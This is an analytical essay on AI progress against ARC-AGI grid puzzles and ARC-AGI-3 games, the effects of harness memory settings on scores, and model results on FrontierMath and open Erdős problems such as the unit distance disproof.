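Doubts about whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned are much older than ARC. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. Researchers later built SCAN, which trains a network to turn simple commands into actions and then tests it on familiar words in new combinations. Accuracy dropped dramatically on the new combinations. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial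 Intelligence*, argue that such failures come from the architecture and that scaling up will not fix them. They also say their argument predicts the persistent difficulty of ARC puzzles.

That prediction has not held up well. Eponon and colleagues could reply that step-by-step reasoning is a patch on an architecture that still guarantees nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* partly supports them, reporting that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But whether recombination is a bottleneck depends on what the whole system can do, and systems that reason step by step now solve nine in ten of the puzzles.

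The best evidence that models combine operations comes from varying how long they reason. LeGris and colleagues gave the 400 training puzzles to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. It solved 25% at low effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high. The weights were the same each time, so the model had the same operations available. For nearly half the puzzles, it had the operations it needed but failed at low effort, most plausibly because it stopped before finding the right combination.

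Its mistakes support the same conclusion. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model make a few edits to the correct program, written with Hodel's functions, and kept the edited versions that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such versions for about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the models' errors. The most common type of mistake, for both people and models, was applying the right operation to the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver has to paint the odd shape red and the rest blue. The most common human mistake is to paint the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. GPT-OSS-120B also used simpler rules at low effort. The programs matching its errors were 29% shorter than comparison programs at low effort and 19% shorter at high effort.

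I would not rely too heavily on the error study, because its method searches only for programs close to the correct one and leaves about half the errors unexplained. Also, a program can reproduce a solver's answer even if the solver reached it another way.

 The training puzzles have also been public since 2019, so GPT-OSS-120B may have practised on them.

### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize believes that models have done a great deal of such practice. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model, but could not tell whether this was deliberate and was not sure how much it helped.

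A model that knows the colour code has seen ARC puzzles, which many people have posted about, but it has not necessarily practised on millions of them. Developers could easily generate that much practice, though. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and then trains on the reasoning that worked. Hodel's code can produce about 1,000 valid examples a second for the median puzzle, although these are new examples of existing rules. According to Moffitt, another generator, BARC, alters and recombines existing puzzles into many thousands of variations. Some developers have disclosed how they trained their models. NVARC used synthetic puzzles, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training to compare it with, so it could not measure how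 much the practice mattered.

Each hidden puzzle is unique as a whole, but it can share most of its parts with other puzzles. ARC Prize's reviewers looked for duplicates in ARC-AGI-2 by asking whether a single program would probably solve both puzzles, and two puzzles with mostly the same parts can pass this check. A model with enough practice could learn which parts tend to go together. A hidden puzzle would then require a much smaller leap from the model than from a person who has never done one. In Chollet's terms, the practice lowers the generalisation difficulty.

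Practice seems unlikely to remove the leap altogether. Ten million practice puzzles would cover less than 2% of the 655 million chains of four functions, and a negligible share of the longer ones. But most of those chains do nothing that anyone would put in a puzzle, so ten million puzzles could cover a far higher share of the sensible rules. Nobody knows what that share is.

CompressARC is a small system that gets no practice on other puzzles. It starts with random weights, trains for about 20 minutes on the one puzzle it has to solve, and then answers. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% in ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore solve some puzzles without having seen similar ones, but these results don't explain scores above 90%.

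### More computation

At any given time, spending more per puzzle usually raises the score. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, had Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. This raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

Scores rose over time while the cost per puzzle fell, so higher spending per puzzle does not explain the rise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calculates that GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle, was about 390 times cheaper than the o3 preview a year earlier. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls GPT-5.6's cost per puzzle negligible. Extra spending also adds less when scores are already high. For example, Claude Opus 5 gained only two points on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize raised its effort from high to maximum.

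Price is an imperfect measure of computation, since hardware improves and companies set prices as they like. Developers may also have moved computation from the test to training. A model that has worked through millions of puzzles needs less searching to solve a new one, and the cost per puzzle does not include that earlier work. Because a low price can reflect extensive practice, it does not show efficiency in Chollet's sense.

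In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that closing the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still needed new science. The score of 92.5% seven months later showed that it was right about accuracy. Spending alone is the weakest of the three explanations. The other two are probably both true: models can now combine familiar operations in ways that are new to them, and practice on similar puzzles has made the necessary combinations easier to find, though nobody has measured by how much.

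Puzzles in the same format cannot separate these two effects, so ARC Prize now wants hidden tests to differ more from anything public. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles and 7.8% on ARC Prize's new interactive games. Two months later, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra was far better at the games.

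## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In one of ARC Prize's games, the screen shows a container, some paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. The player has a few buttons and no instructions. One button turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover what the buttons do, and that the aim is to copy the pattern by turning the container the right way before each dip. The public knows the game only as cd82, because a descriptive name might hint at how it works.

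A grid puzzle from the first two versions shows the solver all the evidence at once, while a player of the games gets evidence only by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities this requires. In cd82, exploration means pressing buttons to find out what they do, and modelling means working out that the container's angle affects where the paint goes. Goal-setting means guessing that the pattern in the corner is a target, and planning means choosing the right sequence of turns and dips. A player who lacks any one of these abilities will fail, so it's impossible to tell from a low score which one is missing.

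### The games and their human testers

Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. A game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, which a player can sometimes complete by pressing buttons at random. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers checked that a million random steps would not beat any level after the tutorial.

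ARC Prize tried to make the games, like the grid puzzles, require only core knowledge. The games contain no words or numbers, no pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted every game to differ from the rest. They judged two games to be probably too alike if one program could play both and still be no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

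ARC Prize published 25 of its 135 games. It keeps 55 others, which it calls the semi-private set, for testing companies' models, and the remaining 55 for its competition.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 paid members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level the first time they played. This selection partly explains why ARC Prize can say that humans can solve 100% of the games, which, as with the grid puzzles, is true only of people collectively. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

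### Scoring by moves

The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. For each level that the system completes,

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to system moves because it thought 50% was too generous for a system that needed twice as many moves as a person. Only moves in the game count, so time spent computing between them doesn't lower the score.

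To find the human figure, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished the level by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. People who gave up do not affect it. A system that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which lets a very good level make up a little for a weak one. (The paper's text puts the maximum at 115%. Its formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%.)

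Later levels count for more. The paper's example is a game with five levels, where the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. Suppose a system matches people on the first level, needs twice as many moves on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

It has finished three of five levels and scores 15% on the game. Perfect play on those three levels would earn only 40%. The overall score is the average across all the games.

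To save money, ARC Prize ends a run once the system has used five times the median number of human moves on a level. A system that needs 100 moves where people need 10 would therefore be stopped before it could earn its 1%. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow solution would earn less than 4% of the level's score anyway, but ending the run also keeps the system from reaching later levels, where it might have done better.

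These rules are from the April 2026 revision of the paper, which also changed the launch scores. The best launch score was 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) in the March version and 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) in the April one. ARC Prize made a larger change in September, when it began publishing scores from a second harness alongside the first.

### Scores below one per cent

No frontier model reached 1% at launch. The April revision reports scores of 0.50% for Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. A system that finished only the tutorial of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%, so the models must have failed most of the tutorials or wasted many moves on them.

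Much simpler programs had scored higher in a preview competition the previous summer. The winner, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached and scored 6.71%. Both explored as widely as they could to find a winning combination by chance. The preview had only three hidden games, so its scores aren't comparable with the launch scores, but a program could evidently win some levels by exploring without understanding the game.

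### What went wrong in the replays

In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays from two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what a button did but did not work out how it fitted into the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one button turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in the paint. It never combined the two to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%. Opus had explored well enough to find both operations it needed, so it seems to have failed at combining them or at guessing the goal.

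The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training data, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout. Comparing a new game with a known one can help, but here a superficial resemblance led the model to waste its moves testing the rules of Breakout.

In other cases a model won a level without understanding how it had done so. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. But all the levels belong to one game, so this is closer to within-task learning than to what Ben did in his six months at the insurance firm.

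The two models had nearly the same score but different weaknesses. Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but had trouble committing to it. In a game about reflections, it correctly described the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize studied a separate run designed to make the model describe its thinking.)

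These replays suggest that the models were bad at forming theories and sticking to them. But a model that kept forgetting its theories would play in much the same way, and ARC Prize already had some evidence that memory was a problem.

### A hand-built harness

Before the launch, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search its history of moves, so that it didn't have to keep every screen in its context. On a variant of the game TR87, this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

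*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that a hand-built harness does well on games its builders have seen and fails on others. The example does not quite fit, because both games were unfamiliar to the researchers. TR87 was not one of the three games they had used, yet the harness helped enormously on it and was useless on the other game. A better explanation is that Opus 4.6 could learn some new games once it had proper access to its own history, while other games required something else it lacked.

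Opus scored 97.1% with the harness even though the game came in the same format as before, so the format cannot have been what held it back in TR87.

### The memory problem

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The result puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI staff reviewed some of the ARC-AGI-3 attempts and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from two features of ARC Prize's harness.

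A reasoning model writes private text, often a lot of it, before it acts. After each move, the harness discarded this text and kept only the past moves and the brief notes that came with them. Sol could see what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens. A player who took 37 moves to finish the tutorial, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59, would soon lose all record of it. Even Anna can remember in the afternoon what she was thinking in the morning, but Sol lost its reasoning after each turn and had only a log of recent messages from which to reconstruct it.

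OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings.

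These figures are easy to misread because the official 7.8% is from the semi-private games and the other two are from the public ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored on the semi-private games a few days earlier. ARC Prize's April paper calls the private games significantly harder, but its later testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores under the official harness, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, fit the paper's version. These figures don't show which of the two models was better.

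Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he said a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, should not be allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He considered it acceptable that scores might not be strictly comparable if companies used different settings, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

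This was a change from April, when the paper ruled out harnesses for official scores because a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". But compaction is not task-specific. The paper also called managing the context a central challenge of the benchmark, and predicted that the companies would build the best general ideas from external harnesses into their own products.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

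In September, ARC Prize used both of its harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness adds the two memory features OpenAI used in July.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
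| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% probably means nothing. Thinking more before each move hardly changes Astra's score with the Provider Adapter but raises it a lot with the Standard harness, presumably because the model loses its reasoning after every move there, and more thinking lets it redo more of it.

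Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as with it set to "low". This may be because at "none" the model puts any reasoning into its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it does a little private reasoning that is then lost. Nobody has tested this.

The bottom row also helps to separate the Provider Adapter's two features, because a model that does no hidden reasoning has none to preserve. The score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of that gain must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation. Preserved reasoning may matter more at higher effort.

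The Standard harness may have improved between July and September, though ARC Prize's post on Astra mentions no change. The model could always have written notes to itself, because the instructions in the April paper already told it that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But in long games in July, old notes could drop out of the history along with old screens, whereas according to ARC Prize's September description, the model keeps its chosen notes throughout the game. If ARC Prize fixed this in between, part of the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% came from the harness.

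Astra was also unusually good at taking notes. It invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what they did and which moves had to come next. A plan in one game reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but none as precise or compact.

### How long the memory lasts

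Notes in the Standard harness last for one game, and ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter does not suggest that its memory carries over between games. A model that has finished 54 games apparently starts the 55th with the same weights and no notes or memory from the earlier ones, so the scores do not directly test Patel's claim about learning on the job.

Other software can give agents memory that lasts beyond a single attempt. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents leave manuals for each other. An agent running on GPT-5.6 scored 100% on the public set, winning all 183 levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. What one model learned was evidently useful to another, but only for the same games. ARC Prize does not count public scores, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the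 public games by replaying human moves.

### Fewer moves than people

Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels, and at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The benchmark score does not reflect a lead this large because its cap gives almost no credit for beating people by more than a small margin.

For this comparison, ARC Prize measured Astra against the median number of moves among people who completed the level. The scoring baseline can differ only when the number of people is even, because it then uses the upper of the two middle values. If anything, this made the comparison slightly stricter than the score. Both baselines leave out people who gave up, so Astra was compared with the more successful testers.

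The frontier models tended either to fail at a game or, once they understood how it worked, to need about as many moves as people did. This suggests that the low scores in the spring came mostly from failing to understand the games, and less from clumsy play. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had expected that an AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person.

Moves are a reasonable measure of experience in Chollet's sense, because players get new information about a game by making them. By that measure, Astra now learns these games from less experience than people do. But Astra may have started with far more relevant knowledge than the testers, which would lower its rating under Chollet's formula.

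The other missing cost is computing. Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The Standard run cost $26,098 and scored much lower. ARC Prize's testing policy limits any single run to $10,000, so it seems to have made an exception for Astra. People were far cheaper, although they needed more moves. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

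### Memory, exploration or generalisation?

Memory is the limit with the clearest evidence, because ARC Prize and OpenAI both changed what a model could remember while keeping its weights fixed. But memory explains less of the progress than the dispute over harnesses might suggest. The following table compares the two models, with Astra at maximum effort.

| Model | Basic harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
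|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added 49 points with the basic harness and 60 with better memory. The comparison between models is rough because the games were different and OpenAI itself ran the tests on Sol. Still, in July Sol had the same two memory features as Astra and scored well under half as much, so Astra must have been better at something else.

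Poor exploration seems the least likely explanation. In cd82, Opus 4.7 found both important buttons within six moves and still scored zero. Bedi's result also suggests this. If the manuals mainly explained the rules, Gemini 3.7 Flash could play the games well once it knew them, so discovering the rules was the hard part. The result is much weaker evidence if the manuals listed the winning moves.

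The remaining step is forming a theory of the game from observations, where most of the spring's failures occurred. Astra was very good at this. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program for finding its way around a maze game, then added one for combat when guards appeared and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to test its theory by checking its predictions against the screen, whereas Opus 4.7 had kept a false theory after winning a level by luck.

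Astra's score could reflect better generalisation or more practice, depending on how new the games were to it. Each private game is new as a whole, and ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones. But they all use the same grid size and the same few controls, and begin with an easy level. The first public games appeared in July 2025, more than a year before the Astra test. As with the grid puzzles, a developer could train a model on many imitations, and ARC Prize's post on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did this.

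ARC Prize has already written a correct strategy for each public game. In a further experiment, it could give these strategies to an older model such as GPT-5.5, keep the memory settings fixed and compare the scores with and without them. A large improvement would mean that the model had been failing to work out the rules or the goal, while a small one would suggest that the problem was planning or memory. This wouldn't show how much practice Astra had, but it would show which part of the task that practice needed to improve.

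### Whether a full score means AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI in September. Its main reason for declining was that the games have closed rules and fixed goals. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra was still well short of a full score.

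This is in some tension with what ARC Prize wrote in May, when the models were failing. It said that the games made the same demands as real-world tasks, and that agents would fail in much the same way on unfamiliar websites and internal company tools. If so, a model that masters the games should now be much better with unfamiliar tools. ARC Prize could reply that failing a simple version of a task is good evidence that a system will fail the full version, but that passing the simple version is much weaker evidence that it will pass the full one. This reply is sound, but it means the benchmark was always better for ruling out AGI than for confirming it.

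OpenAI takes a more favourable view. Besides Brockman's remark about the arrival of AGI, its launch page for GPT-6 Astra says that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3. In July, OpenAI had argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its harness, and that the settings should match those used in practice. On this view, Astra's real score is 99.9%, and the 62.7% score comes from running it with half its memory switched off.

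OpenAI has the stronger argument about memory. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one button press to the next, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. But choosing the higher score does not answer ARC Prize's other objection. A system can learn all of these games faster than people do and still be unable to cope when the rules change halfway through or when nobody can define winning.

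The games are also nearly too easy to be useful for comparing new models. By late November 2026, models newer than Astra included GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, both listed in IT之家's weekly ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The Provider Adapter score leaves almost no room to show whether they are better, though the Standard score still does.

In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It has not published a design for the next one, but says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors. A test of open-ended innovation would be very different from a game whose designer already knows the solution, because nobody knows the answer to an open problem.

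## Open mathematics problems: how far known methods carry

An open problem in mathematics has no known solution for a model to memorise. If the model produces a proof, people or software can check it line by line, and specialists can identify which of its ideas were already in the literature. Open problems are therefore a good test of the recombination account, the view that solving a new problem mostly means combining known operations.

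An open problem doesn't always need a new idea, though. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. The hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. An AI model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets a point if the answer is right, even without a proof.

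When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro 38% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. The first and last scores are for slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the 43 that remain, two of them public, so Astra's score works out to 40 of the 41 private ones.

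OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems that were private before the correction, along with their solutions, so memorisation is a concern. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. Astra missed only one private problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI couldn't see.

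### Problems that nobody had solved

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of the questions that Paul Erdős posed. In August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

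Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also report further attempts by Astra, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures and solved none.

The way the problems were selected helps explain why one model can solve nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3% of Bloom's list. Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem had to know the answer, so existing methods were enough to reach it, at least for that specialist. Bloom's problems are those left after decades of attempts with existing methods, and after AI systems had already solved some of the easier ones. Nobody knows whether existing methods are enough for the ones still unsolved.

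The format also affects difficulty, since a proof is harder to produce than an answer, and a Lean proof can be harder still. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Astra may have found some correct arguments that it lacked the resources to formalise.

The 3% score soon looked like an underestimate of what AI could do with these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large batch of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI did not work under Epoch's budget, so this count is not comparable with the 3% score.

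### The unit distance disproof

The best-documented of OpenAI's results concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved his conjecture about the answer. Nine mathematicians then checked the argument, simplified it and traced its ideas in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

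On a square grid, each point far enough from the edge has four others at distance 1. It has twelve at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid fivefold turns that distance into 1, so each of these points has twelve partners at distance 1 instead of four. Erdős used distances that arise in many more ways and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance 1 among n points, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for arbitrarily large n, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

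It started from Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is one unit from zero and therefore represents a step of length one. Every such step connects many pairs of points.

The model moved to larger number systems, where one ordinary prime can split into many factors. In the mathematicians' simplified version, it splits into f pairs. Each pair can contribute to a product in k + 1 ways, where k is a number one is free to choose, so there are (k + 1)^f products. They fall into at most r^(2f) classes, where r measures how complicated the number system is for its size. Some class must contain at least the average number of products, and comparing the products within it yields at least

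((k + 1) / r²)^f

steps of length one. Normally r grows along with f and cancels the gain. But a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an endless sequence of number systems in which r stays below a fixed limit, so with a large enough k the number of steps grows exponentially.

The points start in a space of many dimensions. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point places them in the plane, and the steps still have length one because they have length one in every coordinate. The number of points n is at most C^f, for some constant C, and each point has on average at least a^f partners, for some constant a above 1. The average number of partners is therefore at least n^(log a / log C). Erdős thought the average could not grow as fast as a fixed power of n like this one.

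Nearly all the methods were already known. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar comparison of products within a class, and other mathematicians had used the Golod–Shafarevich sequences to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Mathematicians had also counted steps of length one within a fixed number system. The new steps were to let the number system grow without limit and to apply the result to a question about points on a plane.

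The model's proof was harder than necessary. It used many ordinary primes, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that one was enough. The simplified proof gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin soon found a construction that raised it to 0.014 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best proven upper limit is still n^(4/3), so the true answer remains unknown.

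### How much invention it took

Noga Alon called the disproof "an outstanding achievement". Bloom was impressed too, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample and a natural extension of Erdős's own grid. He thinks people missed it because few mathematicians would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect larger number systems to help, and also know the relevant number theory. The model had wide knowledge and persisted with an approach that experts might have dismissed.

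Timothy Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, and the experts then need time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits means about a thousand tries, and forty bits about a trillion. The idea is close to Chollet's generalisation difficulty, which also measures what one has to add to existing knowledge, but it includes the cost of searching that Chollet's formula leaves out.

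Gowers's first hints for the unit distance problem are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the grid. Sawin suggested a further hint about number systems of increasing degree. Gowers thought the full list would be fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer list, because it brought several surprising ideas into the subject. He admitted that he was "speculating wildly". He also said he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

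Gowers was relieved to hear that the model had disproved the conjecture. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to require a major new idea. That is less reassuring now, because three of Astra's five solutions to Bloom's problems are proofs.

One of them settles the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. The conjecture states that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain a copy of every tree (a connected network without loops) that has k points. For each ordering of the n points, Astra's proof counts the points linked to the first one, then adds up these counts. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. If the network does not contain the tree, an inductive argument shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any network with more links must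 contain the tree.

Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant. Counting one quantity in two ways is a standard technique, so the hints for the proof might also be short, even though experts had missed it for more than sixty years. Another conjecture, which Astra proved, concerns the maximum number of links in networks that avoid a given pattern. Bloom considers this proof the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians have yet to work out how it relates to earlier research.

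### What remains unchecked

The unit distance disproof is secure. Besides the nine mathematicians' proof, *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines that assumes only two earlier theorems. It is much less clear how the model found the disproof. Alon and colleagues report that it generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Outsiders cannot repeat this because the model has not been released.

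OpenAI published ten more results in August, with Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many (eWeek, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*), so nobody can calculate a success rate from what it has published.

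In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* describes a 165-page proof with a Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million prize for a solution only after formal publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. We could learn more about the limits of recombination from a proof this long than from the unit distance disproof, but only once specialists work out which of its ideas are old.

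The October batch was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These figures don't give a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Some manuscripts have no Lean proof, and OpenAI says these may contain errors. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go should be treated as unverified until others can replicate them.

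### Research without a proof checker

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions where no program can check the answer. They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing for a conference.

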